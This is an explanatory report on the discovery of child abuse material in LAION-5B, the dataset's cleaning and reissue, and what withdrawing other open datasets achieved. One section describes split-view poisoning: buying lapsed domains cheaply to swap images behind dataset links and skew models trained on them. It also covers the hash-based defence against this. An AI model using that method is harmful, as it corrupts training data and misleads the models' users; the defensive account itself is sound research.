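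LAION's own breakdown gives a reason to doubt the second claim. C3P's hashes matched 1,129 links, the IWF's matched 18 and Thiel's matched 1,714, with some overlap. The two charities' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. The remaining links, at least 1,089 and nearly half the total, were found only because Stanford had already searched for them by other means. If exact matching against 16.2 million hashes missed that many, it could easily have missed others that Stanford's search didn't reach. LAION does have a good point about live links, since many of the 2,236 were probably dead by 2024.

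Stanford scanned only LAION-5B for the study (Fortune, 2023), so similar datasets may also have contained abuse material. Thiel suspected that the private datasets behind commercial image generators did, to varying degrees, but outsiders could not run the same search on them.

### Why the filters missed them

The images came from a wide range of websites, including mainstream social networks, and some had got past those sites' checks. Many large platforms compare pictures with hash lists, but Thiel told Hendrix that they usually do so only when a user uploads something. A picture stays up if someone posted it before the platform began checking, or before an analyst added it to a list. LAION's links came from a crawl that reached back many years, so they included such old posts. Platforms could fix this by scanning their old content again.

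LAION's filter for illegal images, as Schuhmann described it in 2021, had two stages. First, CLIP compared each picture with a list of category words and tagged it as sexual, unsure or unlikely to be sexual. Then LAION checked only the pictures tagged sexual or unsure, and dropped those whose caption or content seemed to relate to children. An abuse image could therefore get through if either stage missed it.

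Suppose that the first stage caught one sexual image in three, as the tag did in LAION's hand check, and that the second caught nine out of ten of the abuse images it received. (The second figure is invented.) The whole filter would then remove

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{9}{10}=30\%$$

of the abuse images and let 70% through. The real filter may have done better, since pictures tagged unsure also went on to the second stage. But LAION had little idea how well it did. Schuhmann wrote that the volunteers had inspected pictures that the filter threw out, found many harmless ones among them, and concluded that it was very cautious. Looking at the discarded pictures can show how often a filter removes something harmless. It can't show how often the filter misses something illegal, because those pictures are still in the dataset.

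LAION seems to have relied on much the same approach for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues' paper has one sentence on removing illegal images, which mentions only CLIP. When the Stanford findings came out, LAION (2023) said it had used "rigorous filters" and referred readers to the 2021 description.

Thiel's main criticism was that LAION had apparently not consulted any child safety experts. Some of the words LAION gave CLIP to look for made sense, but others did not, including a term for a legal category. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which taught it little about law, and people who post abuse images are unlikely to label them with that term. Thiel told Fortune that the dataset's builders seemed to be AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures.

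Thiel argued that LAION, with help from a child safety organisation, could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" while building the dataset. Its machines downloaded every picture to compare it with its caption, and could have computed a perceptual hash of each one at the same time.

In principle, LAION should have checked its images against known abuse material before publishing, but this would have been difficult. At PhotoDNA's default speed, the check would have taken decades, so LAION would have had to negotiate faster access or persuade a child protection group to do the matching. LAION also wanted all its software to be open source, and had avoided commercial tools for tagging sexual images for that reason. Exact hashes are easier to share and quicker to compare, but in 2024 exact hashes from child protection charities found only about half of the links that LAION eventually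 removed. Still, even a volunteer group could have asked for those hash lists before publishing, and removing half of the links would have been much better than removing none.

LAION's later account is closer to Thiel's than its first statement was. In August 2024 it wrote that links had "slipped through our filters", that even the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and that anyone compiling web data should get hash lists from expert organisations. LAION presents this as a lesson from the investigation, but its own hand check in 2021 had already shown that the tag missed most sexual images, and the first outside audit found the same weakness a few weeks later.

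By the time of LAION-5B, LAION had trained a much better classifier for sexual images, so the tag was no longer the main problem. Most of the CSAM that Thiel found had high unsafe-content scores, partly because Thiel searched the high-scoring images first. But LAION reported the same pattern after comparing hash lists with the entire dataset, so the pattern is probably real. LAION's software had marked most of the known abuse images as probably sexual, and LAION published the links anyway because it had decided to leave sexual content in and let users choose whether to filter it out.

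LAION could have dropped every link that it tagged as sexual. This would have removed about 3% of the dataset, or 175 million links, nearly all of them to legal pictures. It would probably also have removed most of the known CSAM, without anyone having to identify abuse images. Developers who trained on the dataset could have excluded the same links. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models did not, which Thiel considered a second lapse.

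## How was LAION-5B withdrawn, cleaned and reissued?

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published David Thiel's report, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. In between, it compared hashes of its images with lists of known CSAM and found 2,236 links to remove. It also removed tens of millions of other links, so that the deleted links would not serve as a list of abuse images. The new dataset is safer, but LAION could not clean the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

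### The withdrawal and the dispute over notice

In its statement that day, LAION called the withdrawal temporary and said it would republish the datasets once it was sure they were safe. It took down the older LAION-400M as well as LAION-5B, 404 Media reported. LAION had also spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, and said Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required the immediate deletion of such images. It urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete the dataset or clean their copy.

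LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from the news organisation Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months. LAION argues that Stanford should have followed the usual practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the people responsible and give them time to fix it before going public.

Stanford does not appear to have answered this complaint publicly, but its accounts of the study help explain its actions. The team reported the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P, and Thiel told Hendrix that the person whose tip started the project had already tried and failed to get someone to act.

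LAION has the better case here. Stanford could have told LAION that the dataset contained confirmed abuse images without handing over the links. LAION took the datasets down within a day of hearing, so it would probably have done so weeks earlier. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had shown that this kind of notice could work when they told the compilers of ten datasets about a security weakness, and LAION was among those that adopted the fix (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). Still, earlier notice would have helped only a little, because withdrawing the list would not have removed existing copies, and a hurried repair might even have made things worse.

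### Hiding the deletions

Thiel began the project hoping simply to find and delete the illegal links. But Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's datasets were stored in a system that records every change. Deleting a few thousand links would create a public record of exactly which ones had been removed, and therefore a list of addresses of abuse images.

Turning off the record would not help, because anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one. If $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions, the removed links are

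$$R=D_{\text{old}}\setminus D_{\text{new}}$$

that is, everything in the old list that is not in the new one. If LAION had removed only illegal links, $R$ would contain nothing else.

Thiel therefore told 404 Media that the datasets probably needed to be scrapped. To Hendrix, Thiel suggested that any reissue should leave out far more than the illegal links, for example all sexual images or all images of children. LAION did something similar on a smaller scale and produced two versions:

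- **Re-LAION-5B-research** leaves out the links that matched known CSAM. It also leaves out images with very high unsafe-content scores if their text contains suspicious words, which LAION chose with advice from child protection organisations. LAION puts the total at 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset.
- **Re-LAION-5B-research-safe** also leaves out most other sexual images. LAION gives a figure of 176 million links, or 3%.

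Even in the first version, matches with known CSAM are a tiny share of what LAION removed:

$$\frac{2{,}236}{65{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{29{,}000}$$

The removed links therefore no longer form a ready-made list of abuse images.

Other people can use the same comparison to clean their copies. Suppose a university downloaded a dataset of ten records and their pictures in 2022, and the new version has only records 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10. The university's software compares the two lists and deletes records 3, 5, 8 and 9 with their pictures. Perhaps only record 8 was illegal, but the staff never find out and don't need to. They also lose three harmless pictures, but in the full dataset of billions, such losses matter little.

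### Fingerprints made for another purpose

In March 2023, LAION computed hashes to solve a problem that Carlini and colleagues had found in datasets made of links. It later compared those hashes with these lists.

When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Suppose the gardener who posted a photograph of a wheelbarrow gives up the blog, and a stranger buys the domain. LAION's list still has the address and the caption "Red wheelbarrow full of pumpkins", but anyone who later downloads the picture gets whatever the stranger has put there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different pictures.

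For $60, the team could have bought enough lapsed domains to control about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M. Earlier research had found that changing that share of a dataset was enough to make a model misclassify images an attacker had chosen.

Hashes prevent the swap. The compiler computes a hash $h=H(x)$ of each original image $x$ and publishes it with the link. A user who downloads a picture $x'$ computes $H(x')$ and throws the picture away unless

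$$H(x')=h$$

This calls for an exact hash, because an attacker might be able to alter a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matched the original's.

Exact hashes are much less suitable for finding abuse images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Carlini and colleagues had downloaded the images of an older dataset in 2018, and they fetched the same 3.3 million addresses again in 2023. Of these, 2.9 million still led to an image, but only 1.1 million, or 38% of those images, had the same hash as before. Most of the others had probably changed in harmless ways, but an exact hash would have missed all of them.

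Another difficulty is that LAION's 2023 hashes may not cover all the original images, although LAION describes them as doing so. LAION finished collecting images in January 2022, and its *Questions, answered* explains that it discarded the images after analysing them. Unless someone had kept copies, LAION could only have hashed the images that were still online more than a year later.

### What the matching found

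In early 2024 LAION received hashes from C3P, the IWF and Thiel. Its own log gives these results:

| Date in 2024 | Source | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 22 February | IWF, first list | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, fuller list | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to

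$$1{,}129+18+1{,}714=2{,}861$$

but LAION removed only 2,236 different links, because some links matched hashes from more than one source. The difference of 625 is the overlap.

Longer hash lists did not necessarily produce more matches. C3P's list produced about 81 matches per million hashes and the IWF's about 8. Thiel's list was tiny by comparison but produced the most matches, because Thiel had collected those hashes while studying LAION-5B, whereas the charities' lists cover abuse images from anywhere.

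### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound", which is correct only for working links to images whose exact hashes it had received by July 2024. LAION also concludes that the dataset had one or two thousand links to suspected CSAM "and not larger", but it cannot establish this with its method.

Exact hashes miss altered copies, and no hash list includes images that analysts have never seen. LAION also may not have had every existing hash. When mattmdjaga asked about a smaller LAION dataset in the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member replied that the group probably did not have access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

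Stanford's figures also make the upper bound hard to accept. Stanford found 3,226 suspected instances, 990 more than LAION's supposed maximum, so at least 990 of them did not match anything, even if every link that LAION matched was among them. Some may have been false alarms, but at least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied did not match any link either, and LAION does not say why.

LAION estimates that 1,228 of its 2,236 links were dead, which it gets by subtracting the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. But Stanford had examined only about half a percent of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 may have been working links that nobody had checked.

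Re-LAION-5B is probably cleaner than matching alone would have made it. Most of the known abuse images had high unsafe-content scores, and abuse images that no analyst has seen probably do too. LAION removed tens of millions of high-scoring links to hide the illegal ones, so it must also have removed links to some unknown abuse images. The research-safe version, which leaves out most sexual images, should have the fewest left.

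### Missing records

Re-LAION-5B-research has 5,526,641,167 records, which is fewer than LAION's account of the removals would explain. The original had 5.85 billion, and LAION says it removed 65 million. In billions, this leaves a gap of

$$5.85-0.065-5.527\approx 0.258$$

or 258 million records, about four times as many as LAION says it removed. The English part shows the same pattern. It had 2.32 billion records in the original, according to Schuhmann and colleagues, and LAION's page on Hugging Face now gives 2.16 billion. That is a drop of 160 million, but LAION reports removing only 22 million.

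The 65 million figure looks like an estimate, because LAION reports removing 22.42 million of 2 billion records, or 1.121%, and 1.121% of 5.8 billion is 65 million. But even as a rough estimate, it should not be wrong by a factor of five.

The numbers for the research-safe version add up if LAION removed the 176 million entries from the research version, rather than from the original as it writes. Subtracting them from the research version's 5.527 billion gives 5.35 billion, the total on LAION's page for the research-safe version. The unexplained loss therefore seems to have happened before LAION made the research-safe version.

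In its announcement, LAION does not explain the gap. It may have dropped every link for which it had no hash, since it could not have checked those against the lists. This is a guess, but it would fit LAION's statement that the new dataset contains only links it has checked.

The missing records probably don't harm anyone who trains a model on the data, but they make the clean-up harder to audit. A university that cleans an old copy by comparing it with the reissue will delete about 323 million records without knowing why LAION removed most of them. LAION has to keep the individual links secret, but it could still publish how many it removed for each reason.

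### Private photographs of children

While LAION was cleaning the dataset, the campaign group Human Rights Watch found ordinary photographs of children in it. In June, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. One showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and the data in the file gave both girls' names and the hospital's exact location. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photographs in July. One showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, and the caption gave their full names and the name of their preschool.

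For each report, the organisation had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 records. It was searching for children from particular countries, so its results can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, but there are very likely many more such photographs.

Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links in two batches. LAION wrote that it could confirm private information about children in only some of them, but it removed every link that matched. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had reported were gone from the new dataset. By then it had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in those photographs.

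The two organisations disagreed about who should do more. LAION said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photographs off the public web, and that this was the best protection. Photographs left online can end up in the next crawl, but many families could not have followed this advice. Parents who had never heard of LAION would have had no reason to look for the photographs. Schools and hired photographers had posted some of them, and others did not turn up in an online search. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of YouTube's search results.

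People in the European Union can use a form to ask LAION to remove an entry that shows them. LAION says it will then delete the entry from its own computers and from future releases. This helps only people who know they are in the dataset. LAION can automatically check billions of links against hash lists of abuse images, but no such list exists for family photographs that should have stayed private, so someone has to find each one by hand.

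### Old copies and old models

LAION cannot recall the original dataset. Its *Questions, answered* page says it has no control over past releases that people share by torrent, which sends files directly between users' computers. A host can disable copies on its own site, as Hugging Face did with one user's copy of the original. The notice in its place, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the cleaned version. LAION itself offers only Re-LAION-5B, and people must share their contact details to get it.

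LAION's page for the English research-safe dataset could mislead readers about which models had clean training data. It lists 33 models as trained on this dataset, but one of them, IDEFICS-80B-Instruct, was last updated in October 2023, months before the cleaned dataset existed, so its developers must have used the old one. LAION probably renamed an old page, which kept its list of models.

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models and told Hendrix that thousands of them were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version of the image generator. According to PBS, the Stanford report recommended that reputable platforms stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that when Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to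 withdraw the "tainted models".

Runway, the company that had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's announcement. The model had been downloaded there more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article is by AI safety specialists who had been asking Runway and Hugging Face why the model was still available, and who thought their questions had probably led to its removal. Runway told reporters the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was maintaining. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself.

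The model remained easy to find. Volunteers had put a copy on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after Runway removed the original. In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy, a figure that normally covers the past month. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive page online in July 2026, points to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* belongs to another copy, which was online that August.

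Hugging Face could easily find identical copies of the model, since exact hashes reliably match unchanged files. It disabled a copy of the old dataset but has left these copies of the model online. The model-sharing site Civitai was also still hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives in August 2024. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what the training data was and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

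Plenty of evidence already showed that people misused models of this kind. That November, a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) reported that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to make AI-generated abuse images in dark-web communities. This was less than three months after Runway removed the model, so it is weak evidence about the removal's long-term effect. But offenders who already had the model could keep using it on their own computers, and neither LAION nor Runway could take it away.

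## What did withdrawing other open datasets achieve?

Withdrawing a dataset usually closed its official download page, but researchers kept using the data through surviving copies and derivatives (datasets or models made from the original). Between 2019 and 2025, compilers and hosts withdrew several open datasets besides LAION-5B, over pictures of people who had not consented, racist labels, pirated books and CSAM. Two datasets withdrawn in 2019 probably appeared in hundreds of research papers the following year. Withdrawal did make some original files harder to get, and the criticism behind it made other compilers more careful with pictures of people.

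### MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for training face recognition systems. It had about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had collected from the web without their consent. Most were actors, but *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) also counted 798 journalists and found several critics of surveillance. Microsoft also published a list of a million names so that researchers could look for pictures of the other 900,000 people. One team used the list to gather about 7 million more images.

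Microsoft took the website down in April 2019, within days of critical reports by Harvey and the Financial Times. It told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over" and, Fortune (2019) reported, that a former employee had run the site. Microsoft did not tell researchers in either explanation that there was anything wrong with using the data.

People kept sharing and using MS-Celeb-1M (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) after Microsoft withdrew it. By 10 June the dataset was on Academic Torrents, where people had downloaded it 44 times. That October, a competition at a leading computer vision conference offered entrants a 25-gigabyte file of faces cropped from it. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and put a smaller version on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The dataset's page on Academic Torrents lists the images in two large files and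 has no notice that Microsoft withdrew them.

DukeMTMC was a set of surveillance videos that researchers at Duke University recorded in March 2014 to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next. They pointed eight cameras at campus paths and filmed about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that the university's ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with access to the data only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Several Chinese surveillance companies and two military academies used the data.

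Duke closed the website on 25 April 2019. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper. He wrote that posters at every entrance had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. That is weak evidence of consent, because a student who read a poster about motion research could hardly have guessed who would download the videos. A Duke vice president told The Duke Chronicle that the university had no way of knowing how people had used the videos.

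The two withdrawals had different results. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found the original MS-Celeb-1M still online on two sites, along with five datasets that contained its images and 20 GitHub projects that offered models trained on it. It found neither the original Duke videos nor any model trained on them. But two datasets made from the videos were still available, and one of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, was already much more popular than the original.

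### 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made 80 Million Tiny Images in 2008. Their software searched the web for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and shrank the pictures it found to 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody had removed the offensive nouns, and Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found pictures of people filed under racist and misogynistic slurs. They also objected that nobody in the pictures had agreed to be included. The makers estimated that 23% of the images, or about 18 million, showed people.

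MIT took the dataset offline the same week The Register asked about it. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the makers apologised, said the dataset would not return, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They argued that they could not clean it because there were too many images and each was too small for a person to recognise reliably.

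They could still have removed the worst labels and every picture filed under them, without anyone having to look at the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested checking the labels, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The compilers of ImageNet, another image collection, had checked theirs the year before and removed over 600,000 images in "potentially offensive" categories. But this would not have answered the objection about consent, and it would have missed any offensive pictures filed under harmless labels.

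*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut down. Only the makers of Tiny Images, at MIT, had told people to stop using the data. But researchers had already been using it for twelve years, and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) counted more than 1,700 citations of the paper that introduced it. Copies are still available, and PyTorch-OOD, a software library for testing whether a model notices unfamiliar images, has a tool for loading the dataset. Its documentation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, links to a copy at the Internet Archive and warns that the makers discourage using the dataset.

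CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two derivatives of Tiny Images, are among the most widely used test sets in machine learning, and their compilers never withdrew them. Each consists of 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images that people sorted by hand under ordinary labels such as "cat" and "truck". The new labels removed the slurs, but CIFAR-100 still includes pictures of men, women and children used without their consent. Whether to withdraw a derivative along with its source depends on which faults it inherited, and Luccioni and colleagues complain that nobody checks this systematically.

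### Books3

Books3 contained the text of about 197,000 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, took them from a pirate library and released them in 2020, hoping to give small developers the kind of data that large companies had. EleutherAI then included Books3 in the Pile, where it made up about an eighth of the text.

In August 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that more than 170,000 of the books in Books3 could be identified, many of them by living authors. The same month, the website that hosted the dataset took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Hugging Face later disabled its copy too, but other copies continued to circulate by torrent.

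By then, several developers had already used it. Meta had named Books3 as a source for its first LLaMA model six months earlier. Anthropic had downloaded it in early 2021, according to a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit that authors brought against the company. In April 2023, the company Together had published RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data that included Books3. Cerebras, another company, then removed duplicates from RedPajama and released the result as SlimPajama. Developers who downloaded SlimPajama therefore got many of the pirated books without having to find Books3 itself.

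### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to build software that detects nudity, and there is also a ready-made NudeNet classifier. The collection had been available on Academic Torrents since June 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which had also checked Stanford's matches in LAION-5B, announced that it had searched the images with image-matching software and by hand.

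According to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, nearly 680 images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. That is about one image in every

$$\frac{700{,}000}{680}\approx 1{,}030$$

compared with one link in 1.8 million for suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. The two counts cover somewhat different kinds of material, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. It is also what one would expect, because NudeNet's makers went looking for sexual pictures. C3P did not search for abuse images that it had never seen before, so the real number may be higher.

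C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset or used it or its classifier. It examined 50 of them more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Most of these 50 projects therefore probably never held the illegal files but depended on them indirectly through the classifier. C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. The notice could not remove copies from laboratories that had already downloaded the collection.

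The surviving classifier is less worrying than the surviving images. It reports whether a picture shows nudity, so unlike an image generator it can't be used to make new abuse images. But for six years, these researchers, who were building tools meant to make the internet safer, shared pictures of abused children with one another, apparently without comparing them with a hash list. Checking 700,000 images would have been far easier than checking LAION's billions.

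### An audit without a withdrawal

CommonPool, which the DataComp research project released in 2023, is a list of 12.8 billion image links and captions from Common Crawl. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong and colleagues audited 0.1% of the collection, about 12.8 million records, and found thousands of images containing personal information, including passports, credit cards and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 résumés and cover letters that they could connect to real people. If the sample was typical, the whole collection has about 800,000 of these.

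The audit estimated that hundreds of millions of images contained personal information, including recognisable faces. DataComp had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the software had missed 102 million of them, or about one for every 125 records.

DataComp had not withdrawn CommonPool when the audit came out. MIT Technology Review reported that people had downloaded it more than 2 million times by then, so a withdrawal would have come late. Deciding what to leave out of a cleaned version would also have been hard, because there is no hash list for strangers' résumés or family photographs.

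### How much research used withdrawn data

Peng and colleagues did the most careful study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn. In December 2020 they collected papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or one of their better-known derivatives. They sampled about 20% of these papers, spread across the years of publication, and one of the researchers read each sampled paper to check whether it used the data.

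| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Papers in the sample that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Since the sample was a fifth of the papers, the number of uses in 2020 was probably about

$$\frac{54}{0.20}=270\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{73}{0.20}=365$$

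for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. These are low estimates, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research.

If each of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC was in a separate paper, nearly two-thirds of the papers in the sample that used the dataset came out in the year after Duke withdrew it. Some of the researchers may have begun their experiments before April 2019, but most would have had time to switch to another dataset.

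Of the 73 uses, 72 were of derivative datasets made from the Duke videos, including 63 of DukeMTMC-ReID. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2020), an earlier count by the same group, found at least 135 papers published since June 2019 that used the Duke data, at least 116 of them through derivatives. Reviewers had accepted some of these papers at the field's most prestigious conferences.

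This is strong evidence that withdrawal did not stop the use of either dataset. Withdrawal may still have reduced their use, since research on recognising people was growing quickly and the numbers might have been higher if the datasets had stayed up. Evidence of a later decline is weak. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the two searches used different methods, so the later one may have missed some projects.

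Later work has mostly repeated the complaint without measuring the problem again. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that it is "not uncommon" for withdrawn datasets to remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. Curty (2025), in *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*, found still little research on dataset retraction. Curty searched for retracted datasets in all fields of science and found only 40 records, in five repositories. Retraction Watch, the main database of withdrawn papers, did not cover datasets.

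### How withdrawn data survives

When Duke closed its website, it removed the video its cameras had recorded in 2014, but not two later datasets that contained images of the people in it. The first, DukeMTMC-ReID, was made by using software to crop people from the video frames and sort the crops by person. Another group later used pictures of these people in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces at low resolution. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) shows about 1,600 people whose pictures were reused in this way.

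Making a derivative takes much less work than making a dataset. Duke's researchers had to set up cameras and label people by hand, but as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, DukeMTMC-ReID could be derived from their dataset entirely with software. As a result, a popular dataset acquires derivatives quickly, and its compiler may not know that they exist. Some derivatives, such as MS1M-ArcFace, have names that hint at their source, but nothing in the name "Racial Faces in the Wild" indicates that it was also made from MS-Celeb-1M's pictures.

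Exact copies survive for simpler reasons. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes Harvey as saying that "you can't make a data set disappear" once people have downloaded it. Torrents make removal even harder, because a site such as Academic Torrents supplies a short code that identifies the dataset, while the files come from other users' computers. If the site deletes its listing, the dataset becomes harder to find, but anyone who has kept the code can still download it as long as someone is sharing it.

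Compilers have even less control over models trained on their data. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. Peng and colleagues also read online discussions in which programmers assumed that a dataset's licence did not apply to a model trained on it, because it would be so inconvenient if it did. When Microsoft closed the website, it also took down the official copy of the licence, so new users could no longer check the terms.

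Regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models as well as data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made Ever, a photo storage company, delete customers' photographs and the face recognition models it had built with them. This was feasible because Ever held both. With an open dataset, the regulator would first have to find out who had trained models on it.

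Many researchers also have a practical reason to keep using withdrawn data. To show that a new method is better than older ones, they need to test it on the same pictures. If most earlier results are on DukeMTMC-ReID, a team that avoids it has to rerun the older methods on another dataset or go without the comparison. Other researchers may never have learned of the withdrawals, since after 2019 the MS-Celeb-1M site showed filler text and the DukeMTMC site showed an error message.

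### A procedure for retiring a dataset

In 2021 Frances Corry, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and four others gave the problem a name, in the first version of the paper that became *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. They called it *The Problem of Zombie Datasets*. They assumed that most people who used such datasets meant no harm and simply didn't know that the makers had withdrawn them, or why. The 2022 version sets out what a compiler should publish when it deprecates a dataset, meaning that it formally retires it. Luccioni and colleagues illustrate this with FaceFeels, an invented collection of six million faces for training software to detect emotions. The report has six parts:

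1. The compiler gives its reasons. The FaceFeels laboratory cites the lack of consent and the weak science behind reading emotions from faces.
2. It explains how it will carry out the withdrawal and limit further use. The laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the data, asks another host to replace its copy with a notice within 30 days, and names someone who can answer questions.
3. It lets people appeal against the decision.
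4. It sets a timetable, which should be shorter if the data is doing serious harm.
5. It says what will happen to the data afterwards. Historians, auditors or courts may still need it, so the compiler can lock it away and decide who gets access.
6. It supports a check at publication, in which conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used deprecated data.

Luccioni and colleagues also propose giving every dataset a permanent identifier and recording its status in a central directory. This would fix a problem that Peng and colleagues found. None of the 38 datasets they examined had a stable identifier, and in 42 of 446 cases they could not tell which dataset a paper had used.

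The second part works for FaceFeels because the laboratory had kept a list of users' email addresses. Duke had no such list because anyone could download the videos without giving a name. A compiler that wants to warn its users therefore has to collect contact details from the day it releases the data. LAION does this for Re-LAION-5B but did not for the original.

The publication check would probably do the most good for academic datasets, because researchers need to publish and conferences can refuse their papers. It would have caught most of the DukeMTMC papers if it had covered derivatives. It would not affect a surveillance company that trains a model without publishing a paper, or a company selling a chatbot trained on Books3.

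People who manage scientific data disagree about how much to explain when a dataset is withdrawn. Luccioni and colleagues want the reasons made public, with some leeway where a compiler fears being sued. Guidance from FORCE11, a group that works on research publishing, and the Committee on Publication Ethics recommends keeping a "tombstone page" at the dataset's old address, with a notice that the data is gone. As Curty describes it, the page should leave out the reason when the problem is legal or the data puts people at risk.

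It is usually better to publish the reason for withdrawing a dataset. Microsoft's vague explanations left researchers free to think that MS-Celeb-1M was merely out of date, and a good reason gives reviewers something to act on. If the dataset contains CSAM, the compiler should publish only part of the reason. It should say that it found such material, so that people delete their copies, but it should not identify the files. It also can't keep the dataset in a restricted archive for future historians, as it might with a set of offensive labels.

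### What changed after the withdrawals

The clearest success was with the original Duke videos. Peng and colleagues could not find them online, and only one of the 73 uses in 2020 was of the original dataset. Full-length video shows where people went and who was with them, which cropped pictures of pedestrians do not, so withdrawing it benefited the people filmed. For the other datasets, closing the main download page must have put off some casual users, but there are no good counts of downloads before and after.

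Attitudes changed too, and so did what compilers published next, although it is hard to separate the effect of the withdrawals from that of the criticism that caused them. ImageNet's compilers blurred the faces of people who appeared in its pictures incidentally, and DataComp tried to blur faces from the start. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted ethics guidelines that cover datasets. EleutherAI, which had put Books3 in the Pile, helped make the openly licensed Common Pile in 2025.

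Books3 also gave authors evidence for lawsuits. Because the dataset was public, Reisner could extract the titles, and authors could look up their own books. Meta had named Books3 in its paper on LLaMA, so authors could also connect their books to that model. Most of this evidence came from the data being open. If the host had quietly deleted Books3 in 2021, the developers who already had it could have kept it, and the authors might never have found out.

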